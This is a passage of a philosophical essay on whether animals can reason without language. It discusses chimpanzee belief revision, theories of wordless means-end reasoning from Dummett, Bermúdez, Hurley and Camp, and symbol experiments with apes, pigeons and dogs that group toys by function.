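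The leaf is a good control because an ape that was only put off by seeing something inedible come out of the box should have switched when it saw the leaf too. The chimpanzees seem to have connected the stone with the noise. Jan Engelmann, one of the researchers, says in Scientific American's *Chimps Can Weigh Evidence and Update Their Beliefs Like Humans Do* that it is very hard to explain what they did "without appealing to some notion of reflection".

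But there is a less reflective explanation. The ape may know that food rattles in a box and that stones do too. When she sees the stone, she no longer has any reason to expect food in that box rather than the other. She can stop expecting it there by thinking about boxes, stones and noises, without thinking about her own belief or her evidence for it. Likewise, a detective who learns that the mud on the butler's boots came from the garden can stop suspecting him without thinking "my reason was a bad one". Martin Niederl has also challenged using such undermining evidence to test for reflection in animals, and proposes looking more broadly at how they respond to higher-order reasons.

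Subias and colleagues describe an earlier study by Cathal O'Madagain and colleagues that resembles John Haugeland's example of the person who sees first a deer and then a cow. Chimpanzees chose between two boxes with a reward in each, one larger than the other. The experimenters then turned the boxes, and lenses made the smaller reward look like the larger one. The apes looked in from the top before making a final choice, as if the two views couldn't both be right. Five-year-old children did the same, but three-year-olds did not, although they can talk. So speech isn't enough for whatever ability this test measures, and it doesn't seem to be necessary.

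In the same study, when a partner pointed to the other box, children of all ages checked again and chimpanzees ignored the disagreement. This fits Davidson's view that the idea of error comes from disagreeing with others. But *Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees* reports that chimpanzees did take a rival's choice into account when they could see whether the rival had evidence. They changed their minds more often when only the rival had evidence than when only they did. A difference this large would arise by chance in about four experiments in a hundred (p = 0.043), so the result needs repeating.

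### Dogs, pigs and an unreliable informant

*Nonverbal Rationality?* (Blakey, Rafetseder and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 39 dogs, 21 pigs and 36 two-year-old children could judge evidence by its source. Two people took turns indicating which of two screens hid a reward. One was always right, and the other was right only half the time. They first indicated a screen by crouching behind it, then by lifting a container above it, and finally by making a sound. A subject that had concluded that the second person was unreliable should have distrusted her the first time she used a new action.

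None of the three groups did so. When the subjects later had to choose between the two people, they picked the reliable one 49.78% of the time, about what chance would produce. All three groups followed both people less as the experiment went on. They may have decided that people in general were poor guides to the reward, or just become unsure what to do. Human adults do respond selectively to unreliability, depending on how strong the counterevidence is, according to *Adults show selective responses to unreliability based on the strength of counterevidence*.

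The dogs and pigs had only a few chances to learn that one person was unreliable, so the experiment doesn't show that they can't learn it. Still, a dog that stops searching behind an empty screen has corrected an error, which falls far short of working out where the error came from. The chimpanzees with the stone did better, but their problem was easier because the stone was in front of them.

These experiments make step 3 of the argument from mistakes much less secure. Its defenders could once say that only speakers adjust to the chance of being wrong, or drop a belief when its support is gone, but chimpanzees do both. Defenders can reply that recognising a mistake as a mistake means judging one's own belief false and being able to say why. Hanna Schleihauf told Scientific American that what makes humans special is that "We give and ask for reasons", which is almost exactly how Sellars and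 Brandom describe it. Nothing the chimpanzees did shows that they can do this. But if recognising a mistake requires giving reasons in words, step 3 becomes true by definition, and step 2 then means that nobody can get anything wrong without being able to discuss it. The cases of Searle's dog and Okrent's granddaughter give good reason to doubt that.

The experiments bear less directly on tools, since in nearly all of them the ape has to find food. An ape could weigh evidence about boxes well and still use a stem out of habit. Subias and colleagues mention studies in which apes looked for missing information about where a tool was or what it was like. An ape who checks a tool before using it has some idea of what she needs to find out, but she might still be unable to work out a new way to use it.

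## How could a creature reason about means without words?

An imaginary bird wants the meat in a small bucket at the bottom of a glass tube. The tube is too deep for its beak, and its only tool is a straight piece of wire. The straight wire slides off the bucket's handle, but if the bird first bends the tip into a hook, it can lift the bucket out. Experimenters have given real crows a task like this, but with an imaginary bird we can decide what it has learned beforehand.

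A person might say to herself, "A straight tip won't hold the handle, so I need a hook, and I can make one by bending the wire," but the bird can't. Bending the wire doesn't bring the meat closer, and the bird can't see a hook until it has made one. If it bends the wire because of what a hook would do, something other than a sentence has to connect the bending with the meat.

### Pictures laid over the scene

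A driver in heavy traffic has to judge how fast the other cars are coming and where they will be in a moment. She thinks hard about this without using words. In *Orígenes de la filosofía analítica*, the Spanish edition of *Origins of Analytical Philosophy*, the British philosopher Michael Dummett suggests that she imagines movements and lays them over the scene in front of her. He calls this a *proto-thought* and believes animals have them too. A proto-thought can be mistaken, as when the driver misjudges a gap, but no sentence expresses it exactly.

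Dummett uses an example from the German logician Gottlob Frege to explain why sentences don't fit an animal's thoughts. A dog may stand its ground against one hostile dog but retreat from several, and it may look around as though to make sure there is only one. Yet it has no idea what being bitten by one bigger dog has in common with chasing one cat. The thought "There is only one dog there" contains a general idea of *one* that the dog lacks.

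Dummett also thinks we see at a glance whether things are rigid or flexible, brittle or elastic, because this affects how they can move. The bird could therefore see the wire as something that bends and the tube as something that doesn't. To solve its problem, it would have to picture the straight wire slipping off the handle, then a bent tip catching it, and then its beak pressing the wire against the rim of the tube, all of which it could do without any idea of hooks in general.

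But a bird could just as easily picture the straight wire lifting the bucket. Its knowledge of wires and handles must somehow constrain what it pictures, and the pictures alone don't explain how.

According to Dummett, proto-thoughts occur only as part of what an animal is doing at the time. A person can suddenly remember that she left a document at home and go back for it, but Dummett thinks an animal or an infant can't. Animals can still solve fairly hard problems in front of them. He mentions a pony that came to a cattle grid, lay down and rolled across it.

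Dummett suggests that proto-thoughts are limited to present activity because they consist of images laid over what the animal perceives. This reason is not very convincing, since a person on a train can picture her kitchen. If the bird can picture a hook that doesn't exist, it might also be able to picture the tube when the tube is out of sight. And if a chimpanzee chooses a fishing stem before the nest is in view, Dummett has to say that choosing the stem and walking to the nest are already part of fishing. That may be true, but it makes "present activity" a much looser limit.

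### "This brings about that"

Butterfill (2004), in *Review of Thinking without Words by Jose Luis Bermudez*, explains that the philosopher José Luis Bermúdez credits some animals and infants with structured representations and with reasoning about the consequences of their actions. To reason in this way, an animal has to choose an action because of what it expects the action to bring about, not simply do the most inviting thing in front of it.

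Bermúdez uses a theory called *success semantics* to say what such an animal believes. On this theory, the content of a belief is whatever must be true for the desires that go with it to be satisfied. The bird wants the meat and pulls on the bent wire. It will get the meat only if the tip is holding the handle, so it believes roughly that the tip is holding the handle. But it will also get the meat only if the handle doesn't snap, and it would be strange to say the bird has a belief about that. Bermúdez doubts that the theory is right for human beliefs and proposes it only for thinkers without language.

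Bermúdez also needs a replacement for logic. People reason with words such as "if" and "not", which apply to whole sentences. In *Animal reasoning and proto-logic* (2006), Bermúdez argues that an animal could reason without logical concepts. Instead of "if", it would use the idea that one thing causes another. Instead of "not", it would use pairs of contrary states, such as present and absent, that a thing can't be in at the same time.

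The Stoic philosopher Chrysippus told a story that shows how contrary states can work. A dog chasing an animal reaches a point where the path splits into three. It sniffs two of the paths, finds no scent, and runs down the third without sniffing. A person would reason that the animal took one of the three paths, but not the first or second, so it took the third. The dog might only represent its prey as absent from two paths and therefore present on the third.

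The bird's reasoning would go something like this:

1. A straight tip leaves the bucket where it is.
2. A hooked tip brings the bucket up.
3. This tip is straight, which excludes its being hooked.
4. Pressing the tip against the rim makes it hooked.

The bird then presses the tip against the rim. We have to write these steps as sentences, but for the bird they would be expectations about what leads to what.

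Contrary states can replace "not" only when there is nothing in between. The meat is either in the bucket or absent from it, but a slightly curved wire is neither straight nor hooked. A bird that noticed its wire was no longer straight couldn't conclude that it was ready to use. This matters little to the bird, because it can look at the tip or try the wire. Butterfill points out that Bermúdez is reusing a theory on which "not" changes a predicate instead of denying a whole sentence. The theory is probably wrong about the human word, but it may describe something simpler in an ape.

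According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Minds*, Bermúdez argues that a creature can think about a thought only by holding it in mind, which requires a sentence that expresses the thought. He believes that reasoning with "not" and "every", and reasoning about what is possible, involve thinking about thoughts. He concludes that animals can't reason in these ways, though they may be capable of simpler versions.

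Butterfill doubts both halves of this argument. Someone who thinks that the cat is not here is thinking about the cat, and it is unclear how this involves thinking about thoughts. Bermúdez also argues that sentences are the only suitable vehicle by ruling out the alternatives, but he admits that we have little idea what the vehicle of wordless thought is, so he can hardly have ruled it out.

The bird could manage its four steps even if Bermúdez is right, since none of them is about a thought. He can reply that the fourth step doesn't need an idea of possibility, even though the hook doesn't exist yet, because the bird only has to expect pressing to produce one. In *The Limits of Thinking Without Words* (2007), he also accepts that wordless creatures change their beliefs and behaviour in response to evidence. So a bird whose hook kept slipping could stop expecting this shape to work, though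 it couldn't ask whether it had ever had good reason to expect that.

### Islands of reason

Both Dummett and Bermúdez try to say what goes on in the animal's mind. The philosopher Susan Hurley, in *Making sense of animals*, asks instead what an animal has to be able to do before we can say that it acts for reasons of its own. Her main condition is that the animal can try different means to the same end and use the same means for different ends. It must also be able to make mistakes.

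Hurley cites experiments in which rats keep approaching the place where food usually arrives, even when approaching stops the food from appearing. But rats press a lever less once pressing no longer gets them food. Lever pressing therefore depends on its results in a way that approaching doesn't, which supports Brandom's view that his rat was trying to do more than make a familiar movement.

The rats adjust less consistently when the food itself loses its appeal. If experimenters make rats associate sugar with nausea, the rats quickly become less inclined to approach it. But they keep pressing the lever for it until they have encountered the sugar again and been, in Hurley's words, "reminded that they no longer like sugar". So an animal that is flexible about its means can still be slow to adjust when its ends change.

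Hurley thinks reasons can also be confined to one part of an animal's life, which she calls an "island of practical rationality". A monkey might see that A dominates B and that B dominates C, and treat A as dominant over C without having seen them together. The same monkey might be unable to make this kind of inference about which trees have more fruit. Hurley presents this limitation as a possibility, not as something that has been shown in monkeys.

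Her main evidence comes from Sheba, a chimpanzee in Sarah Boysen's laboratory. Sheba could point to either of two dishes of sweets, but the dish she pointed to went to another chimpanzee and she got the other dish. She kept pointing to the dish with more sweets, and so kept getting fewer. Boysen then replaced the sweets with numerals, which Sheba had already learned. Sheba immediately began pointing to the smaller number, but went back to pointing to the larger one when Boysen brought back the sweets.

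Hurley prefers the explanation that the numerals made a reason available to Sheba. Another possibility is that Sheba knew what to do all along but couldn't stop herself pointing at the larger pile. In a later experiment, five chimpanzees had to choose between a dish of sweets and a numeral. If the sight of sweets were the whole problem, this should have been especially hard, because only one of the dishes held anything sweet. But three of the chimpanzees did as well as they had with two numerals, while the other two performed at chance. Hurley allows that different chimpanzees may need different explanations.

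On her account, the bird must treat bending the wire as one way of getting the meat, and stop bending it if that no longer works. It doesn't need to see that a hook would also help it pull a toy through a fence. It might fail at the tube for the same reason Sheba failed with the sweets. A bird that keeps jabbing at visible meat with a straight wire might do better if a lid on the bucket hid the meat.

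Human reasoning has islands too, where people reason well about one kind of problem but badly about similar ones. In an experiment by the psychologist Peter Wason, people saw four cards marked D, F, 3 and 7 and had to say which to turn over to test the rule that any card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. The answer is D and 7, but most people chose D alone or D and 3. People do much better when the rule says that anyone who takes a benefit must meet a requirement, and the task is to catch cheats. We don't conclude from their mistakes with letters and numbers that they have no reason for what they do when they check for cheats.

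So a bird's failure to use hooks elsewhere wouldn't show that it had no reason for making this one. But Hurley agrees that a reason must generalise to some extent. If the bird could bend only one piece of wire at one tube, we would have little basis for saying it saw bending as a means.

Mistakes are harder to account for. A thermostat also does different things in different conditions to reach the same temperature, but Hurley thinks this gives us no basis for saying that it made a mistake rather than aimed at another temperature. She suggests that animals can be mistaken because their control of behaviour is more complex and because evolution has given it functions. She admits that she has no conclusive argument for this, but adds that concepts wouldn't solve the problem either. If someone with concepts reasons correctly about ranks but wrongly about trees, we can still ask whether they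 broke a general rule or followed a narrower one.

Sterelny, in *Charting control-space*, replies to an earlier version of her argument, *Animal action in the space of reasons* (2003). He agrees that many animals are neither reflex machines nor full reasoners, but doubts that everyday ideas such as belief and intention are the right way to describe these animals. He might ask what information controls the bird's bending rather than whether the bird has a reason.

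### A hook that doesn't exist yet

For the American philosopher Elisabeth Camp, the case is important because the hook isn't there when the bird begins. In *Putting Thoughts to Work*, Camp (2009) connects concepts with the ability to think about things that the present situation doesn't force on one's attention. Reasoning about means gives an animal some of this ability.

Ruth Millikan, another American philosopher, says that simple animals have representations that report a fact and direct an action at once. A hungry animal represents meat as food to eat, and a frightened one represents a predator as something to avoid. Such representations are enough to sort things by need. They don't help with the wire, because there is no hook to perceive and a hook isn't attractive in itself.

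The bird has to represent its situation, with the wire straight and the meat out of reach, and its goal of having the meat. It also has to represent a hooked wire as a way of getting from one to the other. It only entertains the idea of a hooked wire, without believing that the wire is hooked or wanting a hook for anything but the meat. Camp's approach can do without a word for "possible" because the bird takes a different attitude to the hook instead of adding an idea of possibility to it.

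Dummett could accept most of this and say that the bird is picturing the hook on the wire in front of it. He and Camp would differ more over a bird that saw the tube, flew off to where it had once seen some wire, and came back with a hook it had made.

Camp does not think this freedom gives animals thought as flexible as ours. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains her worry with a dog, Fido. If Fido can rearrange the parts of his thoughts, and can think that he is chasing a cat, he should also be able to think that a cat is chasing him, but perhaps he can't. Similarly, our bird may be able to represent a wire lifting a bucket but not a bucket lifting a wire. *Conceptual recombination and stimulus-independence in non-human animals* notes that Camp places animals that reason about means in a middle ground between limited and fully spontaneous recombination, and divides that ground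 into "lean" and "robust" forms.

Quilty-Dunn denies that concepts must be free from the present stimulus. He argues that even perceiving objects involves concepts, and that these develop before creatures can use them in inference. If he is right, the bird may have a concept of the wire before it can reason with it. That would change what we call a concept, but the bird would still have to represent the missing hook to make one for a reason.

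An animal that reasons about means may also need to represent itself. Hegarty (2025) argues in *Practically Rational Animals* that if animals reason their way to new means, they are probably self-conscious. The bird does have to distinguish a bend it can make from one it can only wait for. But this may require only the practical kind of self-consciousness that Hurley describes, in which an animal keeps track of how what it perceives depends on its own movements, without having a general idea of a self.

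### Why the wire will do and a thread won't

A bird could reason that bending a wire will get it meat and still know very little about wire. It might have learned that bent things bring up buckets without knowing that stiffness matters. The philosopher John Campbell proposes that thinking of a thing as a tool requires more. A tool has properties, such as weight, length and rigidity, that it keeps whether or not anyone is using it. Using it intelligently means grasping how those properties affect what one can do with it.

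The wire must be long enough to reach the handle and thin enough to go into the tube. It must also be flexible enough for the bird to bend, which a steel rod isn't, and stiff enough that the hook won't straighten under the weight of the bucket, as a thread would. On Campbell's account, the bird must represent the wire's length and stiffness as making a difference to whether the bucket comes up.

Campbell's account requires more than Dummett's. In Dummett's, the bird sees that the wire is flexible, and it may picture the right movement because of how wire looks. Campbell's bird connects the flexibility with the result, so when the job changes it should choose a different wire, such as a longer one for a deeper tube or a stiffer one for a heavier bucket.

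Even this could be practical sensitivity without detached understanding. Campbell drew a similar distinction in earlier work on space, which *Thoughts about Objects, Places and Times* (1994) discusses. A creature can give spatial relations a causal meaning just by responding systematically to how they affect what it perceives and does, or it can think about them reflectively, apart from its own involvement. The chimpanzees at Gombe may grasp a stem's flexibility only in the first way.

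Primitive interpretation doesn't require reflective interpretation, since an ape can take a stem as a tool without being able to think about flexibility as a topic. But she can hardly take the stem as a tool if she would still expect it to do the job however it changed. Campbell's proposal is best seen as an account of causal understanding of a tool, which an animal could have to a greater or lesser degree.

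### Learning from one's own acts and from the wind

The American philosopher James Woodward explains causes in terms of interventions. Roughly, the shape of the tip is a cause of the bucket's rising if changing the shape, and nothing else that matters, would change whether the bucket rises. A wordless animal could fit this account, because animals intervene on things all the time. Woodward distinguishes creatures by the sources from which they can learn about such connections.

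At the lowest level, a creature learns only from its own acts. Our bird might bend the wire by accident while playing with it, find that the bent wire lifts the bucket, and bend the next wire on purpose. It only needs to represent that *its own* bending leads to meat.

At the next level, a creature also learns from what others do. The bird watches another bird make a hook and then makes its own. It may represent a connection that holds no matter which bird bends the wire, or it may only be copying. If the other bird held the wire in its foot and the observer makes the same shape using the rim of the tube, the observer has probably learned something about the hook and not just the movements.

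At the highest level, a creature can also learn from events that nobody brings about. Suppose the wind blows a bent twig against a hanging basket and the twig catches the handle. A bird that saw this and then bent a wire to lift its bucket would have used a connection it saw in nature to work out what to do. It would have to represent the bent shape as making the difference, whether a bird, an experimenter or the wind was responsible. People do this so easily that they may not see it as an achievement.

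Rats may manage something similar. In 2006, the psychologist Aaron Blaisdell and colleagues taught rats that a light came before a tone and also before food. When the rats later heard the tone, they looked for food, as though the light must have come on. But when they produced the tone by pressing a new lever, they looked less often. They seemed to treat their pressing as the cause of the tone, in which case the tone would no longer be evidence that the light had come on. Rats that pressed for another sound, one that had come directly before food, did look for food, which suggests that pressing didn't simply distract the others.

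Bermúdez's "this brings about that" could belong on any of these rungs. If the bird's four steps are only about what happens when it pushes and bends, the bird is on the lowest rung. It could still solve the problem, but only after learning all four steps from its own experience.

### Could stored associations bend the wire?

A sceptic can explain the bird's success without supposing that it reasons about means. The bird may have often used ready-made hooks to lift buckets, and may also have enjoyed bending wires. Seeing the tube and wire would then prompt it to bend the wire, seeing a hook would prompt it to push the hook into the tube, and feeling the handle catch would prompt it to pull. Each step would lead to the cue for the next, so the bird wouldn't need to think about the meat while bending the wire.

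Showing that the bird had never carried out the whole sequence before wouldn't help show that it was reasoning about means. In 1984, the psychologist Robert Epstein and colleagues taught pigeons to push a box towards a spot on the floor and, separately, to climb on a box and peck a toy banana. When they hung the banana out of reach and put the box elsewhere, the pigeons looked from one to the other, pushed the box under the banana, climbed up and pecked. Epstein argued that this behaviour, which some people would call insight, depended on what the pigeons had already learned to do.

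Changing the value of the meat would be a better test. A chain of cues should still make the bird bend the hook when it has eaten its fill or this meat has recently made it ill. A bird that bends the hook to get the meat should lose interest, though the rats that kept pressing for sugar show that it may first have to taste the meat again. A bird that passed would have met an important part of Hurley's and Camp's conditions, but it would not have met Campbell's, because it could expect bending to lead to meat without knowing that the hook has to hold the handle.

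The sceptic can add that associations may link actions with their results as well as cues with actions. That would explain why the bird stops when it no longer wants the meat. But such associations would meet much of what the philosophers required. If they represent bending as leading to a hook and a hook as leading to meat, and if the bird can combine them in a new case and give them up when they fail, it is hard to see why this wouldn't be reasoning. Hurley judges rationality by what an animal can do, so she says that even if its brain turned out to be an "inscrutable bowl of spaghetti", that wouldn't show that the animal was irrational.

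We can therefore test whether the bird understands the wire by seeing whether its skill transfers to new materials at the tube. Transfer to fruit trees or to its neighbours' ranks would instead show how many domains its reasoning covers. We could offer the bird a flat strip of green plastic that holds a bend, and a shiny length of spring that looks like its old wire but straightens as soon as the bird lets go. If the bird has only learned to bend things that look like wire, it should choose the spring. If it understands that the wire worked because it was stiff enough to hold a bend, it should give up on the spring after a try or two and make its hook out of plastic.

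## Can an animal group things by what they are for?

A bird that gave up on the spring and bent the green plastic instead would be treating its old wire and the plastic as the same sort of thing, although they look quite different. People often group things by use. A tool drawer might hold a saw, a tape measure and a pot of glue, which have little in common except that people use them to make and mend things. To find out whether an animal can also group things this way, an experimenter needs a way to ask it which group a thing belongs to. Several experimenters have done this by teaching animals symbols.

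### Sherman, Austin and Lana

Sherman, Austin and Lana were chimpanzees who had learned to use *lexigrams*, geometric patterns that each stand for a word. Savage-Rumbaugh, Rumbaugh and colleagues (1980), in *Reference*, taught all three to label three edible items as "foods" and three inedible items as "tools". At first the apes put the items into a food bin or a tool bin. Later they saw a photograph of an item, or just its lexigram, and chose the lexigram for "food" or "tool".

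The researchers then tested the apes on things they could name but had never labelled as foods or tools. In the hardest version, the ape saw only the name. The researchers counted its first answer for each name, before it could learn the right one from a reward, and ran the test blind so nobody could give the answer away.

Sherman and Austin passed the final test, making one mistake between them on 16 lexigrams that the researchers had held back, according to Rumbaugh, Savage-Rumbaugh and colleagues (2010) in *The Foundations of Primate Intelligence and Language Skills*. Guessing between two labels would produce a score that good on 16 trials less than once in three thousand attempts. The apes had no smell or colour to go on, and a lexigram doesn't look like the thing it names. Rumbaugh and colleagues conclude that each lexigram made the apes think of the thing it named.

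Lana failed, though she was very good with symbols in other ways. She had learned dozens of lexigrams and could combine them into stock sentences to get food, music, films or a view of the outdoors from a computer. She also asked for the names of things and could tell when a sentence had begun wrongly. Savage-Rumbaugh and colleagues concluded from her failure that an ape can use symbols much as people do without understanding that they stand for things.

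Lana might still have known which things were tools. To label a name, an ape has to know which group the thing belongs to and treat the name as standing for that thing. Lana had learned to sort the six training objects, so she may have lacked only the second ability. Giving her new objects to sort into the two bins would test this. If she put an unfamiliar wrench in with the tools but couldn't label its name, she would have had the category without being able to use a symbol for it.

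### Jack and Jill

Some psychologists thought that results like Sherman and Austin's could be explained without appealing to understanding. In 1978, Savage-Rumbaugh and her colleagues reported that one chimpanzee could use lexigrams to tell another which food was hidden. Epstein, Lanza and Skinner then trained two pigeons, Jack and Jill, to do something similar (*Symbolic Communication Between Two Pigeons (Columba livia domestica)*, 1980).

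The birds stood on either side of a clear partition. Jack pecked a key marked "WHAT COLOR?", and Jill put her head through a curtain to look at a red, green or yellow light that Jack couldn't see. She then pecked the letter R, G or Y. Jack pecked "THANK YOU", which gave Jill some grain, and then pecked the matching colour to get grain himself. After five weeks of separate training and several days of living together, the birds got more than 90% of trials right. When the experimenters covered Jill's letters, Jack chose correctly on 30% of 135 trials, about the same as guessing among three colours.

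Epstein and colleagues described this as a conversation and explained how rewards could have produced every step. Jack pecked the question key because a letter usually lit up afterwards, and the letter was a cue for pecks that led to grain. They said a similar explanation would work for the chimpanzees.

This is a fair warning about the 1978 experiment, but it doesn't apply as well to the food and tool test. Jack and Jill had practised all three pairs of letter and colour, and they never had to decide which of the old colours a new one belonged with. The chimpanzees' test, published later in 1980, can therefore be read as a reply to the pigeon experiment. The apes' researchers also accepted, in Lana's case, that training could produce convincing symbol use without understanding. Sherman and Austin could go beyond their training when the test required it, but Lana couldn't.

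The pigeons did go beyond their training in another way. *On Pigeons and People* (Epstein, 1981) describes a follow-up in which each bird learned both jobs and then had the whole chamber to itself. After looking at the hidden colour, a bird would peck the matching letter, although it no longer had to, then walk across to the colour keys and look back at the lit letter before choosing. The birds stopped pecking letters when the experimenters took the curtain away, and started again when it came back. They seem to have used the letter as a reminder, and only when they needed one. This is some evidence that a pigeon can use a thing for a purpose, but it doesn't show that a pigeon can group different things by what they are for.

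### Is a tool just anything that isn't food?

Epstein had a more direct objection to the food and tool test. In *"Representation" in the Chimpanzee* (Epstein, 1982), he suggests that the apes learned to answer "food" when they salivated and "tool" when they didn't. Food lexigrams had often accompanied food during the apes' training, so they might have made the apes salivate, as food itself does. A new food's lexigram would have the same effect, so the apes would get it right the first time without thinking about what anything was for.

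The psychologists Dalila Bovet and Jacques Vauclair trained baboons to sort food from other objects, and the baboons then correctly sorted objects that had not been part of the training. This is more than eating what is edible and ignoring the rest, because the baboons had to give a learned response to each group. But they could have formed the groups by need. A baboon only has to notice whether an object appeals to it as food, and it needs to know nothing else about the objects that don't, however varied they are.

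An ape can't use its appetite to tell tools from everything else. A hungry ape may want a stick when there are termites about and ignore it when there aren't, and its appetite doesn't distinguish a stick from a useless piece of bark. But Sherman and Austin only had to choose between "food" and "tool", so an ape that understood "tool" as "something I can't eat" could have done just as well as one that understood it as "something for getting a job done".

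Epstein's explanation has some evidence behind it. If salivation determined the answers, apes should tend to mistake tools for food when the tools are often found near it, and he points out that the researchers had reported such errors with a knife and a cutting board. But an ape might also make these errors because it connects a knife with meals, without salivating at the sight of it. Lyn (2007), in *Mental representation of symbols as revealed by vocabulary errors in two bonobos*, went through ten years of vocabulary tests and found that two bonobos tended to confuse things that looked or sounded alike or that often went together.

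Salivation also doesn't easily explain the other results. Sherman and Austin had used lexigrams to ask each other for tools they needed to get food, as Savage-Rumbaugh, Rumbaugh and Boysen describe in *Linguistically mediated tool use and exchange by chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes)*. The names of these tools had therefore often come shortly before a meal. Epstein's explanation works only if the names of foods were so much more closely tied to eating that the apes could tell the difference almost every time. It also doesn't explain why Lana failed, since she had been getting food with lexigrams for years and her mouth should have watered at the ones for foods too.

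Neither point rules out the simpler idea that "tool" meant "not food" to the apes, since an ape could remember which things were edible without salivating. The researchers could have tested this by teaching the apes a third label, with its own bin, for things that are neither eaten nor used, such as pebbles and scraps of cloth. An ape that then put a new key with the tools and a new pebble with the scraps would need to know more than which things it could eat.

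The researchers could also have left food out and asked the apes to separate tools for cutting from tools for reaching. Epstein accepted that chimpanzees might be able to classify symbols for kinds of object that had been paired equally often with food, but said this would only call for a more elaborate explanation and would not be evidence of "representation". An ape that could do this would still be grouping things by something other than their connection with food, though Epstein may be right that the word "representation" adds little.

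### Toys for pulling and toys for throwing

An experiment with dogs comes closer to what is needed, because both of its groups consisted of toys. Claudia Fugazza, Andrea Sommese and Ádám Miklósi, who study animal behaviour in Budapest, published it in *Current Biology* in September 2025. They tested pet dogs they call *gifted word learners*, which learn the names of toys from ordinary play. Fugazza's team has found only about 50 such dogs since it began looking in 2017, according to the American Kennel Club.

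The experiment took place in the dogs' homes and had four stages, which Eötvös Loránd University's *Dogs can extend word meanings to new objects based on function* (2025) sets out:

1. For four weeks, owners played tug-of-war with some toys, which they called "pulls", and fetch with others, which they called "throws".
2. The researchers checked that the dogs had learned the two words. Of the ten dogs that started, eight passed.
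3. For a week, owners played the same two games with new toys, but without using either word.
4. Owners asked for "a pull" or "a throw", and the dog chose from a set of toys in another room that included both old toys and new ones.

Seven dogs (six border collies and a blue heeler) finished all the stages. The toys in each group varied in size, shape and colour, and the researchers had assigned them to games at random, so a dog couldn't tell from a new toy's appearance whether it was a pull toy. On average, the dogs brought the right new toy on 31 of 48 trials, or about 65%. Scientific American's *Some Dogs Can Learn Categories like Human Toddlers Do* gives the chance level as 12.5%, the score expected from picking one of eight toys at random.

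Beating 12.5% isn't quite enough to show that dogs group toys by what they are for, because a dog that simply prefers new toys could ignore the old ones, guess among the rest and score much higher than that. But such a dog should bring new toys of the wrong kind about as often as new toys of the right kind. Each dog made 17 errors on average, and Science News' *Tug or fetch?* reports that most of them were old toys. So on average, a dog brought the right new toy 31 times and a new toy of the wrong kind at most eight times, which suggests that the dogs weren't just guessing among the new toys.

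Some of the errors may also have been sensible. If a dog heard "pull" and brought a toy its owner had been calling a pull for weeks, it did what the owner asked, although the researchers wanted a new toy.

### A group, or a lot of separate memories?

Fugazza says that the dogs extended the words "by recognizing what the toys were for". A simpler explanation is that each toy reminded the dog of a game. The dog had learned that "pull" goes with tugging. When it looked over the toys, a new one reminded it of tugging, so it brought that one. It wouldn't need to think of the pull toys as a group, or to notice that they had anything in common.

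These dogs remember individual toys well. Dror, Miklósi and Fugazza (2024), in *Dogs with a vocabulary of object labels retain them*, tested five gifted word learners two years after they had learned the names of 12 toys, and the dogs still remembered three to nine of the names. A dog that can remember a toy's name for two years can probably remember for a week what game it played with the toy.

But this explanation may not take much away from what the dogs did. A carpenter may know that an odd-looking tool is for scraping only because she once saw someone scrape with it. If she can fetch it when asked for a scraper, she is grouping it by use, even if she relies on that one memory. The dogs did the same with toys that no one had labelled for them.

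Grouping toys would let a dog learn something about a few members of a group and apply it to the others. Suppose an owner starts keeping the old pulls in the kitchen and the old throws in the hall. If the dog then looks for a new pull in the kitchen, where it has never seen that toy, it must be treating the toy as one of the pulls. A dog with only a separate memory of each toy would have no reason to try the kitchen first.

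In ordinary life, ropes are good for tugging and balls are good for throwing. Elika Bergelson, a language scientist at Harvard who wasn't involved in the study, told Scientific American that it separates function from appearance in a way everyday life doesn't. Because the games were chosen at random, the study also separates what people do with a toy from what the toy is good for. A ball could be a "pull" just because the owner had tugged it, so the dogs were grouping toys by how people had used them. The difference is a little like Heidegger's distinction between what can be used for a job and what is to be used for it. We can't tell from this whether the dogs would have noticed that a rope makes a better pull than a ball.

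A toy isn't quite a tool, because a dog tugs a rope for the pleasure of tugging, while an ape uses a stem to get termites. Brandom's three elements of hunger, eating and food apply here almost unchanged, since a dog can want to tug, tug something, and treat it as good for tugging. Hearing "pull" might make the dog want to play tug and look for something to tug. So the dogs may have been classifying by need, if a liking for games counts as a need. An experiment with two kinds of tool that lead to the same food would avoid this problem, because the animal would want the same thing whichever tool it had to choose.

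### Did the words create the groups?

Sherman, Austin and the dogs all learned symbols before anyone tested them, so perhaps the symbols gave them new categories. Training can have this kind of effect in pigeons. According to *Symbolic Representation by Pigeons*, birds that learn to respond in the same way to two different stimuli also form a common representation of them. Teaching an ape to label three objects "tool" likewise trains it to respond to them in the same way.

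But this can't be the whole explanation of what the apes and dogs did with new things. Nobody had taught Sherman that the 16 held-back names went with "food" or "tool", and no owner had labelled the new toys. The animals must have found some likeness between the new things and the old ones that they couldn't have learned from the labels. Sherman and Austin may only have noticed that some things were edible, while the dogs went by the game played with each toy. The labels may still have mattered by making that likeness worth noticing. A dog that has never had to bring "a pull" might remember every game it has played but never use them to sort its toys.

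Fugazza told the American Kennel Club that she doesn't know whether these dogs' vocabulary allows them to form such categories. She guesses that all dogs can do it, since knowing what things are for is useful for survival. *A citizen science model turns anecdotes into evidence* suggests comparing dogs that know the names of objects with dogs that don't, to see how words affect the way dogs think of things.

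Typical dogs can't take a test that depends on words. In *Toy exploration in gifted word learner dogs and typical dogs*, ten gifted dogs each brought the toy their owner named on at least half of the trials, while none of 19 typical dogs got a single trial right. To test typical dogs without words, an owner could hold out a hand, ready to tug, or raise an arm, ready to throw, and see which toy the dog brought. If typical dogs chose new toys correctly, dogs wouldn't need names to group toys by use. If they failed, we would still have to check that they understood the gestures before concluding that they lacked the categories.

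## Do tool-using animals grasp how their tools work?

A dog that brings the right new toy knows what its owner does with the toy, but it may know nothing about what makes a toy good for tugging. People, too, often know which action brings a result but very little about how it does so. Most of us can heat soup in a microwave without any idea of what goes on inside.

Tool use alone is weak evidence of causal understanding. In *More Rope Tricks Reveal Why More Task Variants Will Never Lead to Strong Inferences*, Povinelli and Henley (2020) count insects, fish and marine invertebrates among the known tool users, although probably fewer than 1% of species use tools. They distinguish what a tool does for an animal from what the animal represents about the tool, and note that many field reports describe only what the tool does.

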